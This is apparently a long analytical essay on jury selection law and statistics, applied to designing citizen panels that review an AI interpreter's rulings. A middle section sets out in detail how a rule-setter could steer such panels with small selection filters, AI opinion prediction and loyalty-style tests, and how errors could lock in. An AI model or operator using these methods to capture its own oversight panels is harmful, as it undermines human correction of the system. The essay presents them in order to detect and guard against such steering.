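The side with less support in the pool often wins by chance on a small panel. A larger panel reflects the pool more closely, including any bias introduced by the selection rules. A rule-setter who had already biased the pool would therefore benefit from proposing a large panel, which would also look more democratic.

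### Unanimity and Louisiana's split verdicts

If a verdict must be unanimous, one juror can prevent it. A supermajority rule, which requires more than a bare majority but less than unanimity, allows a verdict despite a few dissenters, and a simple majority rule allows one even if almost half the jury dissents. The next table shows the effect of these rules for a group that makes up 20 percent of the pool, assuming its members on a jury of 12 all vote to acquit and everyone else votes to convict.

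| Votes needed to convict | Jurors needed to block | Chance that the group has enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 93% |
| 10 | 3 | 44% |
| 9 | 4 | 21% |
| 7 | 6 | 2% |

In 1898, Louisiana's constitutional convention let nine of twelve jurors convict for serious crimes that did not carry the death penalty. The US Supreme Court had already barred states from excluding Black men from juries by law, but under the new rule up to three Black jurors could serve without affecting the result. One committee chairman said the convention's purpose was to "establish the supremacy of the white race". The state raised the number of votes needed to ten in the 1970s, and its voters later required unanimous verdicts for crimes committed from 2019 onwards.

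A Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and he received a life sentence. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour and required unanimity for serious crimes in every state. Oregon was the only other state that still allowed split verdicts. The majority described the racist origins of the split-verdict rule but based its decision on what "trial by an impartial jury" meant when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment in 1791, so a state that had adopted the same rule for non-racist reasons would also have lost.

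Justice Samuel Alito's dissent pointed out that Louisiana had readopted its rule in the 1970s, after a new debate, and that respectable bodies elsewhere had supported similar rules. England has accepted verdicts of ten to two since 1967, partly because a unanimity rule lets a criminal prevent a conviction by bribing or threatening one juror. Both arguments are reasonable, but a rule that lets a jury ignore two or three members reduces a minority's influence whatever its authors intended, so an auditor should calculate that effect as well as investigate the motive.

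### Six jurors or twelve

American states have changed the size of their juries more often than the voting rule. *Juries in flux* (Parisi and Singh) reports that, over the last 125 years, 28 states have reduced jury size and three others have allowed non-unanimous verdicts.

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld Florida's six-person juries. It reasoned that the Constitution protects what a jury does, such as bringing the community's judgment to bear on a case, but does not fix its size. The Court thought the difference in how well six and twelve jurors represent a cross-section of the community was likely to be "negligible".

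Smaller juries are less likely to include a member of a minority group. In *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) use the binomial formula to calculate that a group with 10 percent of the population would have a member on 72 percent of twelve-person juries but only 47 percent of six-person juries. These scholars are writing in support of one side, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They also cite a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where Black people made up 25 percent of the jury pools and Hispanic people 8.1 percent. The table compares the actual share of juries with no member of each group with the share the formula predicts.

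| | Twelve jurors: actual | Twelve jurors: predicted | Six jurors: actual | Six jurors: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Black juror | 2.1% | 3% | 28.1% | 18% |
| No Hispanic juror | 40.4% | 36% | 66.3% | 60% |

The six-person juries did worse than a random draw would, perhaps because of strikes or because the make-up of the pools varied from trial to trial. The study found that jury size affected racial representation much more than peremptory challenges did, so a court that abolished them but cut its juries to six might have less diverse juries.

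Size also affects deliberation. According to research reviewed by Calabresi and colleagues, twelve-person juries deliberate longer, raise more issues and remember the evidence more accurately, while smaller groups share speaking time more evenly. It is less clear how many verdicts would change with a different jury size.

The Court relied on some of the earlier research in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), when it ruled that five jurors were too few. It found that smaller juries were less consistent, less representative and less likely to deadlock, which tends to hurt defendants. Most of these findings apply equally to juries of six. The Court admitted that it could not "discern a clear line between six members and five", but left *Williams* in place. A year later, in *Burch v. Louisiana*, it required six-person juries to be unanimous. If five votes out of six had been enough, a group making up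 20 percent of the pool could have blocked a verdict 34 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under unanimity.

Florida's rule is much older than *Williams*. According to *Brief for Petitioner* (Waxman, Eisinger and colleagues, 2026), the state legislature set the jury size at six for all but capital cases in 1877, the month after federal troops left the state. The same Act brought back a test of "integrity, fair character, sound judgment and intelligence" for jurors, much like the one that kept Black men off juries in Alabama. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2026), a civil rights organisation, argues that the legislature designed the six-person rule to thwart Black jury service.

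The timing supports that argument, though it is weaker evidence of purpose than the open statements in Louisiana. The two parts of the Act would certainly have reinforced each other, because cutting the number of seats does the most damage to a group that earlier rules have already made small. A group that made up half the pool would be missing from fewer than 2 percent of six-person juries. If a character test cut its share to 5 percent, it would be missing from 54 percent of twelve-person juries and 74 percent of six-person juries.

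The US Supreme Court is reconsidering the six-person jury in *Kian v. Florida*. Hamed Kian, a chiropractor, continued to see patients after the state suspended his licence. A jury of six convicted him on five counts, each carrying up to five years in prison. On 15 June 2026, the Court agreed to hear his appeal. Argument is scheduled for 13 January 2027, according to the Court's docket page, *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026).

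Kian's lawyers argue that *Ramos* has already undermined *Williams*. They say that if the meaning of "jury" in 1791 included unanimity, it also included twelve members, as English and American writers had said for centuries. Florida replies that the framers never wrote the number into the Constitution, even though most juries of their time had twelve members. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) adds that about 5,000 convictions in the state are on direct appeal, and a ruling for Kian could put many of them in doubt. The other states that would have to change their practice are Arizona, Connecticut, Indiana, Massachusetts and Utah, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (2026), and *Brief for Petitioner* adds Louisiana. Arizona and Utah use eight jurors in these trials.

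A decision based on history would settle the law for American criminal trials, but it would not show how many seats another kind of panel should have.

### How large a random panel must be

In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) use the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, to compare panels of different sizes. For a trait such as age, this measures how far the panel members' values would have to shift, on average, to match the distribution in the whole population.

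They prove that a randomly drawn panel will be within a distance ε of the population on each of ℓ traits, except with probability δ, if its size is at least some constant times

(1 ÷ ε²) × (log ℓ + log(1 ÷ δ))

Population size does not appear in the formula, so a city and a country need panels of about the same size. Extra traits add few seats. Going from 10 traits to 100 adds as many seats as cutting the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent. But halving the permitted distance requires four times as many seats. Ordinary sampling follows the same pattern. If half the population holds a view, the share on a panel of 12 will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. The error falls to 7 points with 48 members and to just under 4 with 192.

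The number of seats needed also depends on the kind of decision. When a panel divides a budget among several projects, the size needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. When it chooses a single position and people differ on which is ideal, the chance of a result far from the best one falls exponentially as the panel grows. A fairly small panel may therefore be enough to avoid a very bad choice, but a much larger one is needed to match closely what the whole population would have wanted.

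These results give growth rates without the constants needed to calculate a specific panel size, such as 12 or 100. They also assume that everyone in the population is equally likely to serve and that the panel reaches a good decision for its own members. A larger panel drawn at random from volunteers would only match the volunteers more closely. Brustle and colleagues leave quotas for future work.

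### When the ruling stands by default

A panel that fails to reach the required number of votes still produces an outcome. In an American criminal trial, a deadlocked jury does not convict the defendant, though the prosecution may retry the case. On a panel reviewing an AI interpreter, the obvious default is that the interpreter's ruling stands, which favours the interpreter and anyone who benefits from its reading. The table gives the chance that a panel of 25 overturns a ruling if members vote as they would have before they were drawn from the pool.

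| Share of the pool that would overturn | Simple majority (13 votes) | Two-thirds (17 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 60% | 85% | 27% |
| 70% | 98% | 68% |

Under the two-thirds rule, most rulings would stand even if 60 percent of the pool thought them wrong. A small bias in selection also has a larger effect under this rule. If a change to the source list cut that share from 60 to 55 percent, the chance of overturning a ruling would fall by about a fifth under a simple majority but by half under two-thirds.

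There is still a good case for a high threshold. People make plans around rulings, and in an evenly divided community a simple majority would overturn half the disputed ones, largely by luck. The next panel might then restore them. A designer could reduce the effect of luck by letting a simple majority suspend a ruling and having a second, separately drawn panel of 25 decide whether to overturn it. If the pool were evenly split, the ruling would be overturned 25 percent of the time. If 60 percent of the pool favoured overturning it, the figure would be 72 percent, compared with 27 percent under the two-thirds rule. This would not help against steering, though, because both panels would share any bias in the pool.

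Reversing the default would make a ruling lapse unless the panel confirmed it. The interpreter's side would then have to persuade the panel, but some disputes, such as who owns a house, need an answer either way. A compromise would borrow from criminal trials, where the state has to persuade the jurors before it can punish anyone. Rulings that penalise a member of the community would need confirmation, and others would stand unless the panel overturned them. The interpreter should not decide which kind a ruling is.

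### One case or many

American jurors usually serve for one trial, whereas Swedish lay judges serve for four years. Members of a standing panel would have time to learn the founding text and could notice when the interpreter treated two similar cases differently. The Gothenburg results also suggest that experienced members are harder to sway. A panel that sits only once has to be taught the text and the system from scratch, which gives the teacher influence over it. If the interpreter's operator does the teaching, even a perfectly random panel may hear only one account of how the system works.

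The longer a panel serves, the more rulings depend on a single draw. Suppose an evenly divided community has 120 disputed rulings over four years, and every panel member votes with their side. If a new panel hears each dispute, each side will probably win between 49 and 71. If one panel hears them all, the side that happened to get the majority will win all 120. The operator would also have four years to learn what persuades the members and offer them favours, and it might delay a difficult case until a hostile panel's term had ended. Small biases can still accumulate over a series of short-lived panels, but the operator has less to gain from cultivating the members of any one panel.

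Reappointment adds a further risk, because members who want another term have a reason to please whoever grants it. Bentham made the same complaint about special jurors. There is better evidence about professional judges. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) found that elected judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. A single term removes this incentive, which is why judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve one twelve-year term. Members could still hope for a job with the operator afterwards, so that would need a separate ban.

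Ancient Athens enrolled 6,000 jurors for a year and, by the fourth century BC, assigned them to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. A review panel could work similarly. Officials would draw 200 people for a single two-year term, have an independent body train them, and choose 25 by lot shortly before each hearing. With 30 hearings a year, each person would sit on seven or eight cases over the term, enough to gain some experience. The balance of opinion among the 200 would typically differ by chance from that of the population they were drawn from by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 10 for a single standing panel of 25.

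## How rule-setters could steer panels reviewing an AI interpreter over decades

A rule-setter could tilt hundreds of review panels the same way, without rigging any draw, by making a few small changes to the selection rules, each with a respectable reason. Nobody has tried this, because no review panel exists. The mechanisms come from the history of juries, but it is an inference that together they would give a rule-setter control over a text's meaning.

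### Five small filters

Suppose a community's founding text requires a weekly day of rest. Half the members read the rule strictly and half read it loosely. Panels of 25, chosen by lot, settle disputes over the AI interpreter's rulings by simple majority. Over some years, the rule-setter adopts five rules:

1. Panel members must have lived in the community for ten years.
2. Officials update the source list only every four years.
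3. Anyone who fails to answer a first letter comes off the list.
4. Candidates must pass a test on the founding text.
5. Members serve without pay.

Most of these resemble rules that courts have used. Suppose loose readers are 5 percent less likely than strict readers to pass each one. After all five, about 77 loose readers remain for every 100 strict readers (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The table shows the effect, assuming everyone votes with their own camp.

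| Filters in force | Loose readers' share of the pool | Chance that they have a majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 48.7% | 45% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 40% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 35% |
| 4 | 44.9% | 30% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 26% |

No filter moves the pool by more than 1.3 percentage points. But at 30 hearings a year, panels would decide 300 disputed questions in ten years, and the loose reading would win about 78 of them instead of 150. If members sided with their own camp only 70 percent of the time, the effect would be smaller, and the loose reading would win about 120.

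Precedent makes the tilt last. Suppose each decision binds later cases unless 17 of the 25 members of a later panel vote to overturn it. With all five filters in force, about 17 percent of strict readers' attempts to overturn a decision would succeed, compared with about 1 percent of loose readers' attempts. If every question came up once more in the next ten years, the number decided the loose way would fall from 78 to about 68.

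Suppose reformers remove all five filters after the first ten years. Each camp could then overturn a decision about 5 percent of the time. The pool would be fair again, but ten more years of hearings would raise the loose readers' total only from 78 to about 86, so most of the skewed decisions would stand.

Losses compound in real selection systems. In Wayne County, the share of names from mostly Black areas fell at three successive stages. *Fair Juries* (2023), a law review article, argues that much of what makes a jury fair or unfair happens long before candidates reach the courtroom, and mostly out of public view. The historical record includes no rule-setter who tilted several stages over decades to control how people read a text. The nearest cases, such as the UK Parliament's repeated changes to the property threshold for Irish jurors, concerned trial verdicts.

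### Weaknesses particular to a fixed text

A group that keeps losing in court can usually campaign to change the law. If nobody can amend the text, the group can only try to change how the text is read, by influencing the interpreter and its reviewers. They would have plenty to decide, because a constitution's original words leave some questions open. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how a country could write and revise the constitution of its own AI model, calls these questions the "construction zone", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Lawrence Solum.

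As with a citizenship rule, the interpreter might have to decide who may review it. Suppose the text reserves the right of review for "members in good standing", and the interpreter decides that anyone who has broken the rest-day rule is not in good standing. The ruling would mostly disqualify people who read the text loosely. They could ask for a review but could not sit on the panel. A designer could give such disputes to a separate body and keep the old rule in force until that body decides.

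Somebody must still write the first set of rules. Beltoft and colleagues cite the political theorist Jon Elster on this bootstrapping problem, in which the authority that would make a founding process legitimate cannot exist before the founding. They conclude that the designers should be open about who they are, who gave them the task and who they answer to.

Another weakness is that if panels approve the rules for their successors, a camp that wins a majority by luck can use it to improve its chances next time, even though the process looks democratic. Suppose a panel votes on the rules every four years, and the winning camp always adds a filter like those above. One camp or the other would win the first five votes in a row about 15 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if the pool stayed even. After five straight losses, the other camp would have only a 26 percent chance of controlling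 the next vote. Delaying each rule change for several terms would make camps less tempted to do this, and requiring another body's consent would make it harder.

A competence test can also turn into a loyalty test without anyone changing its rules. Suppose the test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, and a well-prepared candidate gets each question right 90 percent of the time. She passes 96 percent of the time. The examiners then replace some questions with ones based on disputed rulings, and use the interpreter's reading as the correct answer. If she disagrees with those rulings and answers sincerely, her chance of passing changes as follows:

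| Questions on which her sincere answer counts as wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 19% |

Each year's rulings would add more such questions. Candidates could give the expected answer without believing it, but then the test would favour people who hide their views. Asking candidates what the interpreter decided, instead of what the text means, would test their knowledge without requiring them to agree.

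The panels' decisions might also shape the interpreter. Caputo likens training data to legal precedent. If the operator trained the interpreter on panel decisions, any bias in the panels would spread to rulings that no panel reviewed. Excluding those decisions from training would prevent this, but the interpreter might then keep repeating errors that panels had corrected. A designer who wants the interpreter to learn from panels has even more reason to protect how they are selected.

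### How well AI predicts opinions

To choose effective filters, a rule-setter needs to know which ordinary traits go with which reading of the text. A legislature in 1876 had to guess, but AI systems could now help by predicting people's opinions from personal data, though the evidence on how well they do this is mixed.

Much of the research concerns digital twins, AI models that receive a person's past answers and respond to new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and tested it in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. It scored each prediction from 0 for the worst possible miss to 1 for an exact match with the person's real answer. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model that knew only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for one that knew nothing about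 the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

Closeness is a poor guide here because a model can score well on it by giving everyone a typical answer. A rule-setter needs to know who differs from whom, and correlation measures this better. The average correlation between twins and their human counterparts was weak, at 0.197, as was the 0.145 for the model with demographic facts alone.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results from existing records. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best correlation was 0.59. Part of the difference may be because these test questions came from the same survey as the background data, while Peng and colleagues used new studies.

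Better methods also make predictions more accurate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that predicts a person's answer to a question by working out what the answer depends on and searching the person's earlier answers for relevant evidence. With a small language model, this raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 57.3 to 62.3 percent measured against one set of the participants' answers, and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent against another.

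Rule-setters can steer panels even with weak predictions, because a filter only has to shift the average. If two camps are the same size and a model sorts people evenly between them, a correlation of r means that the model identifies a person's camp correctly (1 + r) ÷ 2 of the time. The last column below shows what share of the people whom the model labels loose readers a filter would have to remove to make loose readers 5 percent less likely to get through. The conversions are rough because the studies covered many kinds of question.

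| Data | Correlation | Right about the camp | Share of labelled people to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts, Peng and colleagues | 0.145 | 57% | 30% |
| More than 500 answers, Peng and colleagues | 0.197 | 60% | 23% |
| German household survey, Kinzinger and Hartmann | 0.59 | 80% | 8% |

The rule-setter could run the model on survey data rather than on the candidates, find that people who moved to the community recently tend to be loose readers, and then propose a ten-year residence rule. The published rule would not mention opinions, and the officials applying it would not need to know why he had chosen it.

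However, evidence from a mock trial suggests that ordinary traits may be poor substitutes for opinions. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) gave 410 people recruited online a questionnaire and asked them to decide a wrongful dismissal case. A model trained on 273 of these people correctly predicted 81.8 percent of the other 137 people's verdicts, compared with 69.3 percent for the majority view of three professional jury consultants who saw the same questionnaires. Judging by the reported error rates, always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57 percent of the time.

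The model did just as well without demographic information. Nearly all of its predictive power came from questions about attitudes, such as beliefs about fairness and discrimination at work. This is only one case, and demographic facts may still be useful when attitudes are unknown. But the result suggests that a designer should worry most about intake forms that ask for opinions, especially if the operator can read the answers before selection is complete.

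Lawyers already use commercial tools of this kind. *Stacking the Deck* (Serra, 2026) describes AI products that score and rank potential jurors and recommend whom to exclude. Serra argues that postcodes, surnames and ways of speaking can stand in for race in these products, and reports that in tests the tools gave users advice on getting around *Batson*. A judge who asks why a juror was struck may learn only that the software gave that person a low score.

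In July 2025, the American Bar Association's ethics committee told lawyers to acquire a general understanding of how a juror-ranking program works, according to ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*. A lawyer with only a general understanding may not notice that a combination of harmless-looking traits predicts a juror's race or view of the case.

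Lawyers in ordinary trials also have little time to use these tools, because they usually get the list of jurors only on the day of the trial, according to a jury consultant quoted in ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors*. The operator of an AI interpreter could have much longer. If officials drew each panel from 200 people serving two-year terms, the operator could study all 200 and watch how they voted. A late draw would still stop it from knowing in advance who would hear a particular case.

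### Who chose the participants in AI constitution projects

Public-input projects for AI constitutions show who has controlled selection so far. These projects asked people which principles a model should follow and did not have them review its rulings, but the organisers faced many of the same choices.

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to produce a public constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers did not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not allow it.

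The organisers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without the screen had produced poor data. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, citing a finding that 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests the screen could have excluded a large minority. People who had never read about AI or discussed it would still have to live with its effects, and they might have wanted different rules.

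The organisers also made choices after recruitment. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 more, and 275 remained after moderation. The organisers removed duplicates, offensive statements and proposals they thought training could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

To choose among the rest, the organisers sorted participants into two opinion groups and multiplied each statement's rate of agreement in one group by its rate in the other. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each. This protected the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also favoured uncontroversial statements. The organisers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as the company's own. Huang and colleagues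 acknowledge that many of these decisions were subjective, and they published the data so that others could check their work.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its own rules for model behaviour, and changed some of those rules where people disagreed. For a separate dataset called CoVal, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. The company also funded outside teams to test ways of gathering public input, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. A panel of such people might be slow to overturn an AI system's rulings even if its members matched the population in age and income.

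The companies have kept the final decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that major developers have explored public input but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it calls a crucial part of training (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Beltoft and colleagues name the philosopher Amanda Askell as the constitution's primary author.

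The process in *Living constitutions* would give citizens more power. Anyone could propose a provision or contest an existing one, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a committee of 25 developers and 25 citizens, with the citizens chosen by lot from 1,000. Some simulated citizens acted in bad faith by trying to insert harmful provisions. The constitution stayed at least 90 percent free of harmful provisions in nearly every run until more than 55 percent of citizens were acting in bad faith.

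They then varied the share of developers. When at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, a committee with 25 percent developers typically produced a constitution made up almost entirely of harmful provisions, and one with 75 percent developers produced almost none. But the simulation assumes that every developer is honest, so this result was close to inevitable. It shows that whoever holds a secure majority controls the text, and a 75 percent share would give developers that control even if they had something to gain.

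Beltoft and colleagues recognise that more developers means less power for citizens, and that whoever designs the process makes value choices that no public has authorised. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in separating the roles. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly would still need selection rules, so whoever wrote them would have to be independent too.

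A company can reasonably choose the participants when it is asking for advice, but doing so would be a conflict of interest if they could overturn the rulings of the company's own system.

### Why errors might last

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which examines the effects of very rapid AI progress, discusses lock-in, or arrangements that let a group entrench its views for a very long time. Rulers have always struggled to keep loyal supporters because people change their minds and die, but the paper argues that AI supporters could be far more dependable. It also notes that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their key texts unchanged.

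An AI interpreter that kept the same training could read a fixed set of rules the same way for decades, including the rules on who may serve on its review panels. Human officials, by contrast, sometimes undermine a bad rule by applying it carelessly, and their successors may read it differently. The community would also build its habits and contracts around the AI's rulings, which would make even a clear mistake hard to correct.

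This part of the argument is speculative. Lock-in research mostly concerns regimes with far more power than a community's legal interpreter would have. Operators may replace their AI systems often, and a new model might interpret the text differently, although an operator who wanted continuity could test it against past rulings before release. Consistent interpretation can also be an advantage, because it would protect a fair selection rule from later pressure to bend it.

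### Objections to the steering argument

Selection rules can drift without anyone intending it, as Hartford's disappearance from the federal court's jury list showed. The five filters would skew the pool by the same amount whether or not anyone planned them, but accidental filters should partly cancel out. If each were equally likely to reduce either camp's share, five would split three to two about 63 percent of the time, leaving the pool only 1.3 points off balance. All five would reduce the same camp's share about 6 percent of the time. They will cancel less often if one camp has more people who are poor or move frequently, because many selection rules remove such people. A lopsided pool is therefore a reason to fix the rules, but weak evidence that somebody planned the result.

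Rule-setters may also misjudge how people will vote. The Florida and North Carolina studies of race in the pool, for example, pointed in opposite directions for white defendants. Suppose a rule-setter has a 70 percent chance of guessing correctly which camp each filter will hurt. On average, three and a half of the five filters would work as intended and one and a half would backfire, for a net effect of about two filters. Loose readers would then win 40 percent of the votes instead of 26. But a rule-setter who could see how panels voted would learn from his mistakes, and he would have decades to do so.

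Opinions also shift. Some of the teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion on AI could change from one day to the next, though views about a founding text may be more settled. A residence rule that favours strict readers today could favour loose readers in thirty years, once their children had grown up in the community. Such shifts weaken filters based on ordinary traits much more than they weaken a test marked against the interpreter's rulings, because the test selects people who agree with the interpreter, whatever their other traits.

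A more hopeful objection is that people have reversed exclusion before. In *Strauder*, *Norris* and *Batson*, over more than a century, the US Supreme Court ruled against excluding Black people from juries, though the Equal Justice Initiative's *Race and the Jury* notes that discrimination continued after *Batson*. California's legislature changed the state's jury selection law in 2020 on the recommendations of a critical report, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *States' Failure to Collect Juror Race Information Contributes to Whitewashed Jury Box*.

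These reversals show that lock-in is not inevitable, but they took a long time and depended on outsiders. Norris won only because the US Supreme Court could overrule Alabama's jury commissioners and the state's highest court. A community whose AI interpreter had the last word on every question would have no such court unless its designers created one.

Some changes to selection rules are improvements even if they alter decisions, such as the new tests for strikes in Washington and California. The American Statistical Association notes that these tests direct courts to consider whether a lawyer questioned struck jurors more, or differently, than the jurors who stayed. Wayne County's extra letters to Detroit probably changed some verdicts too. Treating every rule change that helps one side as steering would protect any existing imbalance. A rule that brings a missing camp back into the pool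 will help that camp win more cases, which gives its opponents an obvious reason to call the change rigged.

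## Testing for steering and guarding against it

An auditor who suspects steering can define the groups that might matter, count their members at every filter, measure the gaps, test whether chance could explain them, and look for the filter responsible. This works well when the gap is large and someone recorded the trait, but poorly for a small skew in panelists' opinions, which is the most likely form of steering on a panel that reviews an AI interpreter. A designer therefore also needs safeguards that do not depend on detecting steering.

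### Defining the groups and the benchmark

The auditor should list the groups she will test before seeing any data. If she tests twenty groups and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, on average one will look suspicious by chance.

She then needs a benchmark, meaning the share each group would have in a fair pool. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court examined the grand juries of Hidalgo County, Texas, where 79.1 percent of residents were Mexican-American. Leaving out everyone born abroad lowered that figure to 76.1 percent. Counting only people aged 25 or over with some schooling lowered it to 65 percent.

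Comparing a pool only with eligible people can't reveal bias in the eligibility rules. If a residence rule excludes many people who read a founding text loosely, a pool can match the eligible population exactly and still lean towards the strict reading. The auditor can check for this bias by also comparing the pool with all adults.

### Counting people at every filter

Fukurai and Butler, in *Sources of Racial Disenfranchisement in the Jury and Jury Selection System*, divide American jury selection into eight stages, which an auditor can use as a checklist. The first stage, setting the boundary of the court's district, is easy to overlook. A rule-setter who moves a town into another district removes its residents from the pool without changing any list. Another stage, assigning jurors to particular courts, can favour one court over another.

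The auditor needs to know how many people from each group entered each stage and how many got through. Few courts can supply these numbers. Rose and Gutierrez (2018), in *Jury Pool Underrepresentation in the Modern Era*, found almost no datasets on the subject and assembled their own from federal courts serving 764 counties. Black and Latino people were underrepresented nearly everywhere. A pool of 40 to 60 people typically had one to three fewer members of each group than the group's share of the population would predict. An auditor should therefore expect a gap, and a gap alone is weak evidence of steering.

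### Measuring the gap

**Absolute disparity** is a group's share of the community minus its share of the pool, in percentage points. **Comparative disparity** is the absolute disparity divided by the group's share of the community. If a group makes up 10 percent of the community and 5 percent of the pool, the absolute disparity is 5 points and the comparative disparity is 50 percent.

The table shows both measures for *Castaneda* and three later challenges: *Duren v. Missouri* (1979) and *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010) in the U.S. Supreme Court, and *United States v. Slaughter* (2024) in the Second Circuit.

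| Case and group | Community | Pool | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Castaneda*, Mexican-Americans | 79.1% | 39% | 40 points | 51% |
| *Duren*, women | 54% | 14.5% | 39.5 points | 73% |
| *Berghuis*, Black residents | 7.28% | 6% | 1.3 points | 18% |
| *Slaughter*, Black residents | 21.2% | 16.1% | 5.1 points | 24% |
| *Slaughter*, Hispanic residents | 28.4% | 19.4% | 9 points | 32% |

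Many American courts have treated an absolute disparity of 10 points or less as acceptable. Under that rule, a group that makes up 8 percent of a community could be entirely absent from the pool without exceeding the limit. Nash (2026), in *Absolute Disparity at the Absolute Limit*, cites an estimate that the rule blocks most challenges over missing Black jurors in 75 percent of US counties.

Comparative disparity, by contrast, can make a small shortfall look large when the group is small. If a group makes up 2 percent of the community and 1 percent of the pool, the comparative disparity is 50 percent, although a pool of 100 is missing only one person. Rose and Gutierrez describe one proposed limit of 50 percent, and another of 15 percent that rises to 25 percent for groups that make up less than 10 percent of the community. Both gaps in *Slaughter* exceed the 15 percent limit but would pass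 the 10-point rule.

### Testing the gap against chance

If officials draw n people at random from a population in which a group's share is p, they should draw about n × p members of the group. The standard deviation measures how far the actual number typically strays from that:

√(n × p × (1 − p))

About 95 percent of random draws fall within two standard deviations of the expected number. A larger gap is therefore hard to attribute to chance.

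*Castaneda* is the classic example. A grand jury in Hidalgo County indicted Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American, in 1972 for burglary with intent to rape, and a trial jury convicted him. Under the Texas key-man system, commissioners appointed by a judge had chosen whom to summon for the grand jury. They summoned 870 people in 11 years, and 339 had Spanish surnames. The calculation runs as follows:

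- Expected number: 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688
- Standard deviation: √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12
- Gap: (688 − 339) ÷ 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

The Court put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^140. Texas suggested that differences in schooling might explain the gap, but even with the 65 percent benchmark, the expected number is about 566 and the gap is still about 16 standard deviations.

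The calculation rules out a fair draw, but it cannot show why the commissioners chose as they did. A lower court suspected that they had simply picked people of their own social class. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the figures and a selection method open to abuse were together enough to require an explanation from the state. Texas never called the commissioners to testify. Three of the five commissioners who chose Partida's grand jury were Mexican-American, but the Court's majority refused to assume that people never discriminate against their own group. A review panel's designer should be equally wary of treating a rule-setting body's diversity as proof that its rules are fair.

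The test's result depends heavily on sample size. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population, a pool of 50 should include ten of its members, and the gap exceeds two standard deviations only if that number falls to four or fewer. On a list of 50,000 names, a shortfall of 200 people, or 0.4 percentage points, exceeds the same threshold. The test shows whether chance is a plausible explanation for a gap, and the disparities show whether the gap is large enough to matter. Nash argues that courts should use all three measures together. In a 2014 ruling summarised by Justia, the federal appeals court for the western states stopped relying on absolute disparity alone, but it still requires challengers to show that a gap is legally as well as statistically significant.

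### Finding the filter responsible

*Duren* set out what a defendant must show to challenge a jury pool under the fair cross-section requirement:

1. The missing group is a distinctive one in the community.
2. Its share of the pools is not "fair and reasonable" given its share of the community.
3. The shortfall comes from systematic exclusion, meaning that the selection process itself causes it.

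The state can then defend the rule by showing that it serves a significant public interest.

Billy Duren could meet the third condition because he had counts from two stages. Jackson County, Missouri, excused any woman who asked, and its questionnaire carried a notice addressed "TO WOMEN" explaining how. Women were 54 percent of adults but only 26.7 percent of the people summoned. The county gave summoned women another chance to decline, and treated any who failed to appear as having declined. Of those summoned, 741 of 2,992 women (25 percent) appeared, compared with 4,378 of 8,205 men (53 percent).

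An auditor can compare filters by dividing one group's pass rate by the other's. If the questionnaires went to women and men in proportion to their numbers, a woman was about 31 percent as likely as a man to reach the summons stage. Once summoned, she was 46 percent as likely to appear. Both filters were biased, and together they made her about one-seventh as likely as a man to reach the pool.

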